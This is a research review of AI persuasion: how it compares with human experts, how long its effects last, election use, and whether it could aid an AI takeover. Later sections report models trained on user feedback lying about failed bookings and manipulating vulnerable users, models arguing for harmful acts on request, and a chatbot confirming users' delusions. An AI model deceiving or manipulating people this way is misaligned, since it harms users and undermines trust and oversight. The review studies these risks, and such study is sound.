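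Another view is that persuasion is dangerous, but other dangers from AI will come first and matter more. An AI able to build weapons or copy itself across the internet might have little need to persuade anyone. Barnes argued that once AI is superhuman at strategic planning, we should worry about it seeking power in general, with manipulation as just one of its tools. Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that an AI will find much quicker routes to power than helping human politicians. This argument counters Linch's claims that persuasion is central to the earliest routes to takeover and is among the most important capabilities to worry about, but it gives no reason to think that humanity is safe.

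Ranking persuasion below other AI risks doesn't make it unimportant. By Barnes's tenfold comparison, someone who put the risk from standard alignment failure at 10% would put the risk from persuasion at 1%. She thought the smaller risk was well worth working on if there was something useful to do, though she warned that most past alarms about declining public judgement had been mistaken. The dangers are also hard to rank separately when one can lead to another. If an AI adviser talks officials out of testing a new model, and that model later helps someone make a biological weapon, the bad advice will have been part of the cause.

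## Whether AI is more persuasive than people, and how long the effect lasts

Mercier expects AI's persuasive ability to level off not far above that of the most charismatic people, while Linch expects it to rise much higher. Experiments can't settle this, because they only test existing systems. Leading models now change people's opinions more in short written conversations than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. Most of that change disappears within a year. Nearly all the evidence comes from paid participants discussing public policy with a stranger.

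### From a draw to a lead

A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand provided some of the first evidence that a chatbot could shift a stubborn belief. Participants talked with GPT-4 about conspiracy theories. According to Linch, belief in the theories fell by 20% and was still lower two months later, a much better result than earlier attempts had achieved. The study included no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether a well-informed person would have done as well.

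Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert, though a language model wrote all the replies. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about the same amount in both groups, which suggests that the arguments accounted for most of the change. In Tomaino's studies, people who thought they were talking to AI changed their views more, but those conversations were about matters of opinion, where facts count for less.

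Early studies comparing AI directly with people usually found that neither was clearly more persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling et al., 2025) combined seven studies and found no significant difference.

### AI against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

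| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None required | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | Four qualifying rounds | 5.6 |
| World-championship debaters | About five practice conversations each | 6.0 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by about 14 points compared with the control group, and no individual human persuader did better. The experts could win bonuses of £1,000, so they had an incentive to persuade. The canvassers, who earned £140 an hour and had a week to study the issues, raised agreement by 6.9 points.

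The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool to help them catch up. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The debaters still finished 4.1 points behind.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked better. The AI normally produced a 294-word message in less than a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did only about as well as the coached debaters.

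So the AI's sentences were not individually more persuasive. This matters little for a text-message campaign, which has no reason to slow its AI down. It matters more in person, where people speak much faster than they type and a good canvasser might close part of the gap. The experiment also stopped people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that this may have slowed them down. The experiment needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaign could give its staff prepared arguments.

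### Why more claims persuade more

The researchers think the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

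Making more claims might persuade better because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about, or because people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, but they count against the idea that human warmth gives people an advantage in this format. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in most of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

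False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This counts against Mercier's view that people are good at checking what others tell them. His best defence is that the participants had only a few minutes, little at stake and no friend to ask. Someone deciding how to vote could look up the most important claims later, but few people would check more than two or three claims out of 37.

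The number of claims AI makes probably explains much of its advantage over people typing, but adding facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested seven leading models on two American policy questions, instructing them either simply to persuade or to persuade with information. The information instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models much less so. GPT-5 moved about 20% of people to the other side of a yes-or-no measure with the plain instruction, compared with 11% when it had to concentrate on information. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that urged people to act, such as by calling their representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion. These tactics weren't assigned at random, so part of that association may arise because models suggested actions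 to people who had already changed their minds.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

A larger project had already looked at how developers or campaigners could make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversation turned out to be 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers then measured what each of several changes added:

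| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

To pick the best draft, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each draft would change the person's mind. They trained it on 56,283 conversations, less than a five-hundredth of the 30 million that Barnes imagined someone buying for $100 million. The method added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, which were already more persuasive. But it made an open model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a company that kept its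 most persuasive model private would not prevent others from building a fairly persuasive one.

Personal information made the models' messages surprisingly little more persuasive, given how much people worry about political messages aimed at individual voters. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, the models in the *Science* study were given only details such as a person's age, party and stated reasons for an opinion. An assistant that has processed someone's email for three years would have far more information, and we can't infer from these results how much that would help it persuade them.

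Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but became no more persuasive.

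The researchers estimated that an AI using every method combined could move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Listeners don't seem to notice the inaccuracies, so someone who wanted only to persuade would have little reason to avoid them.

### Candidates and campaign adverts

People may be harder to sway on their choice of president than on a policy they have hardly considered. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could sway voters in experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, talking for about six minutes with an AI that favoured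 Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the two previous presidential elections.

Participants' views shifted even though, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, they knew the AI would try to persuade them. The 3.9 points measure movement on this scale, not a change in vote share. One of the journal's referees, reviewing an earlier version of the paper titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, noted that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had switched sides. About a third of the effect remained after a month.

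Chen and colleagues compared newer models with adverts. A video raised the share of people in favour of lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while AI raised it by 20.3. AI also did better when it argued against a higher minimum wage, moving 13.6% of people compared with an estimated 5.9% for an advert. The second comparison is less reliable because the advert failed to load, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier experiment. AI was more persuasive with willing listeners, but it also took more of their time. The videos lasted no more than a minute, while a typical conversation went on for seven turns.

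### From opinions to actions

An AI seeking power, or a person using AI to seek it, would need people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, using their own names and email addresses. Talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the next.

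The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their views, but it was the worst of the eight strategies in the second study at getting them to sign. A mixture of all the strategies worked best. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while most of the signatures it got came from people who already had.

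Given that split, a would-be autocrat might not need to convert opponents if AI could get lukewarm supporters to turn up, donate or pressure officials. The split also means that opinion surveys, which supply most of the evidence on AI persuasion, may be a poor guide to how much AI could help such a person.

AI also outperformed canvassers at getting people to act. In the fourth experiment of the contest with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

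Linch objects that this overstates the result, because people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. By contrast, the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Those donors also gave their own money, not part of a bonus they had just received, as the participants did. The experiment does show that AI can change what people do and not just what they tell a researcher, but it gives little evidence about whether AI could get someone to risk a job or a prison sentence.

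### What remains after months

In September 2026, the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up on donations, after about four and a half months, found no remaining effect from either AI or the canvassers. The researchers had not registered these follow-ups in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

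It is still impressive that 15 minutes of text had any effect ten months later. People who were only trying to please the researchers would probably have forgotten what to say by then. But a shift of two points on a 100-point scale is small. It would move someone's agreement with a policy from 48 to 50.

An average can also hide large differences between people. A 1.9-point average could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that five people in a hundred moved 38 points and the rest didn't move at all. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message and found that about half barely moved, while the others moved a lot early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back. The study was small and followed people only to the end of one conversation, so we don't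 know which of them stayed persuaded. These differences matter for the takeover arguments because a plan that needs only a few committed helpers could succeed with an effect that hardly shows up in the average.

Repeated conversations could matter much more than a single one. Suppose someone discusses the same question with a persuasive AI every month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one. Their opinion would eventually cycle between about 21.5 points above its starting level after each conversation and 8.6 points above it just before the next. If later conversations added half as much, the figures would be about 10.8 and 4.3.

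The 40% is roughly the share of the effect that remained after a month in the *Science* study, which used an older model. The rest of the example is assumed, and people might instead get bored, start to argue back, or come to trust the AI more. But the example shows why fading protects people better against a campaign, which may have to pay to reach them again, than against an adviser they return to by themselves.

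### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

One experiment has tested repeated influence in conditions close to ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They told it to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation.

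Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely enough to detect. A single open conversation on the same subject, which other participants had at the end, moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated that hidden persuasion would change the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

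Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it is connected to jobs and money, and they later added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, 40% of the people with a biased chatbot never saw it mention basic income. This can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose earlier conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

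People with the biased chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often.

The study by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence so far against the idea that a company could quietly change its users' politics with a line of hidden instructions. It is weaker evidence against the risk that a trusted AI adviser could mislead a user with a single well-timed lie, told in answer to a question, since the AI would not have to raise the subject itself. The researchers also used a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train the model to persuade. The study lasted four weeks, which is a short time to earn someone's trust, and the participants knew they were in a study.

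### What the experiments leave out

AI's lead over human experts held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, but people who would never volunteer for such a study may respond differently. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A friend or family doctor might be far more persuasive than the AI, and an AI that someone has relied on for years might do much better than one they have just met.

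Nearly all the conversations were in writing. Moore and colleagues found that AI could also persuade people through speech, but their test had only 24 participants and didn't compare the AI with a human speaker. We therefore don't know whether an AI would be more persuasive than a skilled politician in an hour-long spoken conversation.

Ethics rules also limit what AI may do in an experiment. A university would not normally allow AI accounts to pose as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, as they did in a covert study on Reddit. Experiments that follow the rules could therefore understate what an unscrupulous user might achieve. And because researchers told the models to persuade, the results don't show whether a model would try to persuade people without being told to.

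Most importantly, the opinions were mainly about public policy, and many people hold such opinions loosely. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is a partial exception, since it found changes in moral judgements that were still present about two weeks later. But only 47 people, with an average age of about 23, completed the follow-up, and judging a moral question differently is a smaller change than giving up a religion or abandoning one's family.

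None of these experiments tested whether an AI could win lasting obedience. Researchers didn't ask participants to keep a secret from an employer, break a law, or continue helping the AI after learning its goal. To get an engineer to ignore a shutdown order, an AI would have to overcome the engineer's training, colleagues and fear of punishment. A lead of about six points over a canvasser is almost no evidence of whether it could.

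## Whether AI shapes people's thinking outside experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's lead over human experts in experiments, but that lead doesn't show how much AI changes minds in ordinary life. Linch ranked AI below professional persuaders in the wider world because its visible effects, as of October 2026, were much smaller than the experiments suggested. Linch gave this general impression more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty, but allowed that experimenters and users may not yet be getting the best out of the latest models.

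A lack of visible effects is hard to interpret. AI may be bad at persuading people outside the laboratory, few people may be using it to persuade, or it may be persuading people where nobody has measured the effect.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

The strongest evidence that AI's ability to persuade carries over to real life comes from an experiment whose participants didn't know they were in one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta".

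The researchers describe their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, AI wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account published the winner, usually within the hour. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply:

| Who or what replied | Share of replies that won a delta |
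|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from earlier posts | 18% |
| AI trained on replies that had won deltas in the past | 9% |
| Human commenters | 3% |

The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of the forum's regular commenters and 98% of those with a long record of winning deltas. As in the laboratory, personal information made little difference. The researchers also report that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments.

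According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, but they evidently allowed invented trauma.

The forum's users had not consented to the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, though the university told 404 Media that such recommendations were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

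The 18% success rate for personalised replies may be too high. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left 583 out of the analysis that later disappeared from the forum. If none of the missing posts led to a delta, and they were spread evenly across the groups, the rate would fall to about 8%, still about three times the human rate. The comparison with humans is also weaker than the comparison among the three kinds of AI reply, because it wasn't randomised. The human average includes people who quickly wrote a single sentence, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts and could invent a life story to suit the argument.

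Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI to take power would lie too. Linch also compares the experiment with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments on similar posts at about the 78th percentile of human replies. The comparison suggests that laboratory tests may understate what AI can do. But the gap could have other causes, since the Zurich team used several models and rating an argument is different from being persuaded by it.

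The experiment barely tests the attention problem, because everyone who posts on this forum has asked for an argument. More than four in five AI replies still earned no delta, and a delta may mark only a small concession that the poster later forgets. The abstract nevertheless describes the results as approaching "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks", which is a large claim to base on a high rank among forum commenters.

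### Campaigns and the 2026 midterms

In American politics, people who persuade for a living have mostly used AI for other things, though we would expect them to be starting to persuade with it if it does so better than professionals and costs less. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events, follow opinion on social media and make adverts. AI agents that would phone voters and try to win them over were still "on the horizon". Democrats had been much slower to adopt AI, partly because they worried about privacy and their own jobs.

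This fits Linch's judgement, but there are other explanations. The strongest evidence that AI could beat canvassers appeared only in June, and campaign staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to ignore it. Chen and colleagues' estimates also suggest that a campaign would spend most of its money finding people willing to talk. Sales and fundraising would be a better test than politics, because a firm can count how much money each conversation brings in.

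Many officials feared that AI fakes would sway the 2024 election, but The American Prospect (2026) concludes that the fakes voters encountered, including a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice, had limited impact. The 2026 midterms also gave little sign of a large effect. Before the vote, strategists and experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that AI adverts appeared to be effective. Afterwards, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that they had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the most frequently deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, and Republicans suffered heavy losses despite using AI more.

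None of this evidence measures the adverts' effect on the vote. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and a party can lose for many reasons unrelated to its adverts. To isolate the effect, a campaign would have to show the adverts only in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with votes elsewhere. Still, the results make it hard to believe that AI adverts already outweigh everything else that decides an election.

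Fakes could also do damage that wouldn't show up in election results. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor warns that a fake video of a politician doing something bad can leave negative feelings even in voters who know it is fake. Another expert, Nathaniel Persily, worries more that people will dismiss real recordings as fakes. That would affect society's ability to correct itself more directly, because a leader recorded abusing power could deny it more easily. So far, these are expert warnings rather than measured effects.

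### Influence operations

Governments also use AI to spread false stories abroad. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. They had used ChatGPT to write the stories and invent seven reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. This gave the operatives access to readers who already trusted the outlet. These reports don't show how many readers believed the stories, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches.

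Chatbots can also spread propaganda without their developers or users intending it. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. A voter who used one of these tools to check the video could therefore have become more convinced by it, because two seemingly separate sources had made the same claims.

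### What voters asked chatbots

Few Americans seem to have used chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October. Only 8% were using chatbots for this purpose, although about half of adults use them for something. Of that 8%, 71% used them to check claims they had come across, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Those wanting suggestions make up about 3% of adults, or more than eight million people. The survey didn't measure whether they followed the suggestions.

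*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research that found political questions made up 5–18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. In these questions, users mostly asked for facts, such as the date of the election, and far less often for a judgement.

Most of the factual answers seem to have been right. Bode and Groome describe one audit in which chatbots were about 92–95% accurate on when, where and how to vote, though less accurate in Spanish. McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), included worse results. According to a summary of her report in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a study of seven chatbots found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% contained errors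 that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. When NPR pushed five chatbots to recommend candidates, four produced lists. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

A wrong deadline can stop someone from voting, but scattered mistakes may not favour either side. If the recommendations all favoured the same side, they could matter much more, since eight million people would be enough to decide many close races.

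Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against false conspiracy theories, such as the claim that voting machines were rigged. But most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

### A week of conversations with Claude

If the arguments about trusted advisers and drifting values are right, the effects should be strongest in people who use AI often and for personal matters. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, including 4% who use them almost constantly, and one in ten use them for emotional support. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is weak evidence about personal conversations, because its chatbot brought up politics without being asked.

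Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* gives the best view of such conversations. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated them, which allowed the researchers to look for patterns without reading users' private messages. The ratings covered three ways in which a conversation might undermine someone's judgement:

| What the conversation might distort | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe risk | Share with signs that it happened |
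|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. The average rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who uses AI mainly as a confidant.

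In most of the conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, the user led and the AI agreed too readily. The AI seldom invented falsehoods. In some of the worst cases, it told users over dozens of messages that they were right to think relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and the users responded with bigger claims. In other conversations, it wrote romantic messages that users sent and immediately regretted. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept it, and some of them ended relationships or lost money.

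These rates are rough. When the researchers compared Claude's ratings with human ones, the two were within one severity level of each other more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard for such rare cases. If Claude wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe reality distortion, these errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases it found. The study probably also missed real harm, because it couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, and people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

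The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose during the summer and then fell. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase was gradual, and a change in who left ratings could also explain it. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the risk also rose within those subjects.

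Users rated the risky conversations higher than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But they gave poor ratings when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Training a model on these ratings might therefore teach it to avoid advice that backfires quickly and to confirm pleasant delusions.

Anthropic's own training method looked less harmful than that. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite answers that take over the user's judgement. Picking the highest-scoring replies didn't make such answers much more or less common.

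### Delusions and dependence

*Who's in Charge?* also cites reports that link long conversations with chatbots to delusions and real-world harm. Together with the Claude conversations, these reports show that a chatbot can go along with a delusion for a long time. The reports can't show how often this happens, because they leave out people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well.

Reports of psychosis among chatbot users are also weak evidence that chatbots cause it. Suppose two people in every 10,000 would develop a psychotic illness each year even if AI didn't exist. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year, and many would be talking to a chatbot as they became ill. Some might talk to it more because they were ill. Researchers could learn more by randomly giving some vulnerable users a chatbot that gently challenged strange beliefs, then comparing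 how they did with how other vulnerable users did.

The same problem arises with dependence on AI. In about a quarter of the Claude conversations where users seemed to depend heavily on it, friends, family or other support were absent, estranged or rejected. The chatbot may have displaced those people, or the user may have turned to it because there was no one else.

### Politicians and officials

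Very little of this evidence is about the people whose judgement matters most in the takeover arguments. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. The AI could influence which arguments they make, but they may decide what to say before asking it for help with the wording.

To find out whether leaders defer to AI, researchers would need to know what officials asked it, whether they checked the answers, and how often they then changed a decision. Outsiders rarely see such records. An AI adviser's influence on a minister would also be much harder to spot than a campaign advert, so the lack of visible AI influence in the midterms is weak evidence about whether AI sways leaders.

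### Many people harmed and a society that cannot recover

Even a rare effect can involve many people. If all chatbots had Claude's rates and people held 100 million conversations with them a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. The researchers offer this as an illustration and call the 100 million figure conservative, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. The number of people affected could be smaller than 76,000, because one distressed person could account for dozens of these conversations.

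Harm on this scale would be a serious public health problem, but a society could suffer it and still correct its mistakes. Suppose chatbots badly distorted the judgement of one person in 1,000, chosen at random. Among a billion users, that would be a million people. In a legislature with 500 members, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one member was affected, but practically no chance that a majority were. If the AI had mostly confirmed what each person already suspected, the people affected would also be wrong about different things. One of them could still do great damage in a powerful job, such as running an AI company or commanding an army.

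A small error shared by nearly everyone could do more to weaken society's ability to correct itself than severe delusions in a few people. If officials, journalists and scientists all became slightly too willing to trust AI on some important question, none of them would seem deluded, and doctors would have no cases to report. An election wouldn't expose the error if both parties had made it. Researchers could compare people who use AI with people who don't, but the comparison would become less informative as non-users got more of their news and advice from users.

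## Whether AI systems influence people for goals nobody gave them

When Claude told users that they were right to think their relatives were stalking them, it did harm, but there is no sign that it had the lasting goal that the argument for an AI takeover requires. Reports of "manipulative AI" tend to mix four kinds of behaviour, which differ in where the goal comes from:

| Kind of behaviour | Where the goal comes from |
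|---|---|
| Manipulation on request | Someone tells the AI to change people's minds |
| Learned manipulation | Nobody asks for it, but training rewarded or demonstrated behaviour that sways people |
| Deception as a means | Someone sets the AI a task, and it deceives people in order to finish |
| Machine agenda | The AI influences people for a lasting goal that nobody gave it |

Researchers have documented all of these except AI systems influencing people for goals nobody gave them. The closest evidence concerns models that try to get high scores from whatever grades them in training.

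### Manipulation on request

Many models will try to talk people into terrible things if asked. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, told leading models to argue for 600 claims, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to the idea that you should abduct people for ransom. Another AI played the listener, and a separate one judged whether the tested model had tried to persuade. GPT-4o-mini tried to convince the listener to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade on about 30% of the most ethically fraught topics.

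Google started work on the problem after the researchers reported it, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme claims. Training can also remove this restraint. GPT-4o refused 10–40% of the clearly harmful requests before the researchers trained it on harmful examples, and almost never refused afterward. None of this is evidence that the models had an agenda of their own, because the researchers supplied the goal.

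The test measured attempts but not whether they succeeded. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards with one-sided arguments, while others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to push them towards one choice. In some conversations, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt. In others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

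In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions asked for such tactics. When the instructions gave the model a goal but didn't ask for manipulation, 8.8% of replies contained one. The second case is closer to manipulation as a means to a goal. It may be a mild form, because the tactics included appeals to fear, which are common in ordinary political argument.

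Gemini did not reliably influence people more when it manipulated more. On public policy, it changed people's views about equally well under both sets of instructions. In the finance and health experiments, the instruction to manipulate helped on some measures and not on others. People changed their minds less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other people. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, a developer who counts a model's manipulative replies before release will learn little about how many people's minds it would change.

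### Manipulation that training teaches

A model can learn to manipulate people if training rewards it for pleasing them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with a small model that already had safety training. They had it talk to simulated users who gave each reply a thumbs up or down, trained it towards the replies users liked, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to lie about failed travel bookings, telling customers who couldn't see the error that the booking had gone through.

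In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model also learned to recognise them and behave properly with nearly everyone else. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users. However, the users were easy to recognise because their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users would usually give less obvious clues.

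The obvious remedies worked badly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the model was allowed to reason privately before replying, its reasoning showed some signs of strategy but mostly justified whatever training had rewarded, which looks more like a learned habit than a plan.

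El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, similarly found that models trained to compete for simulated audiences became more deceptive. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

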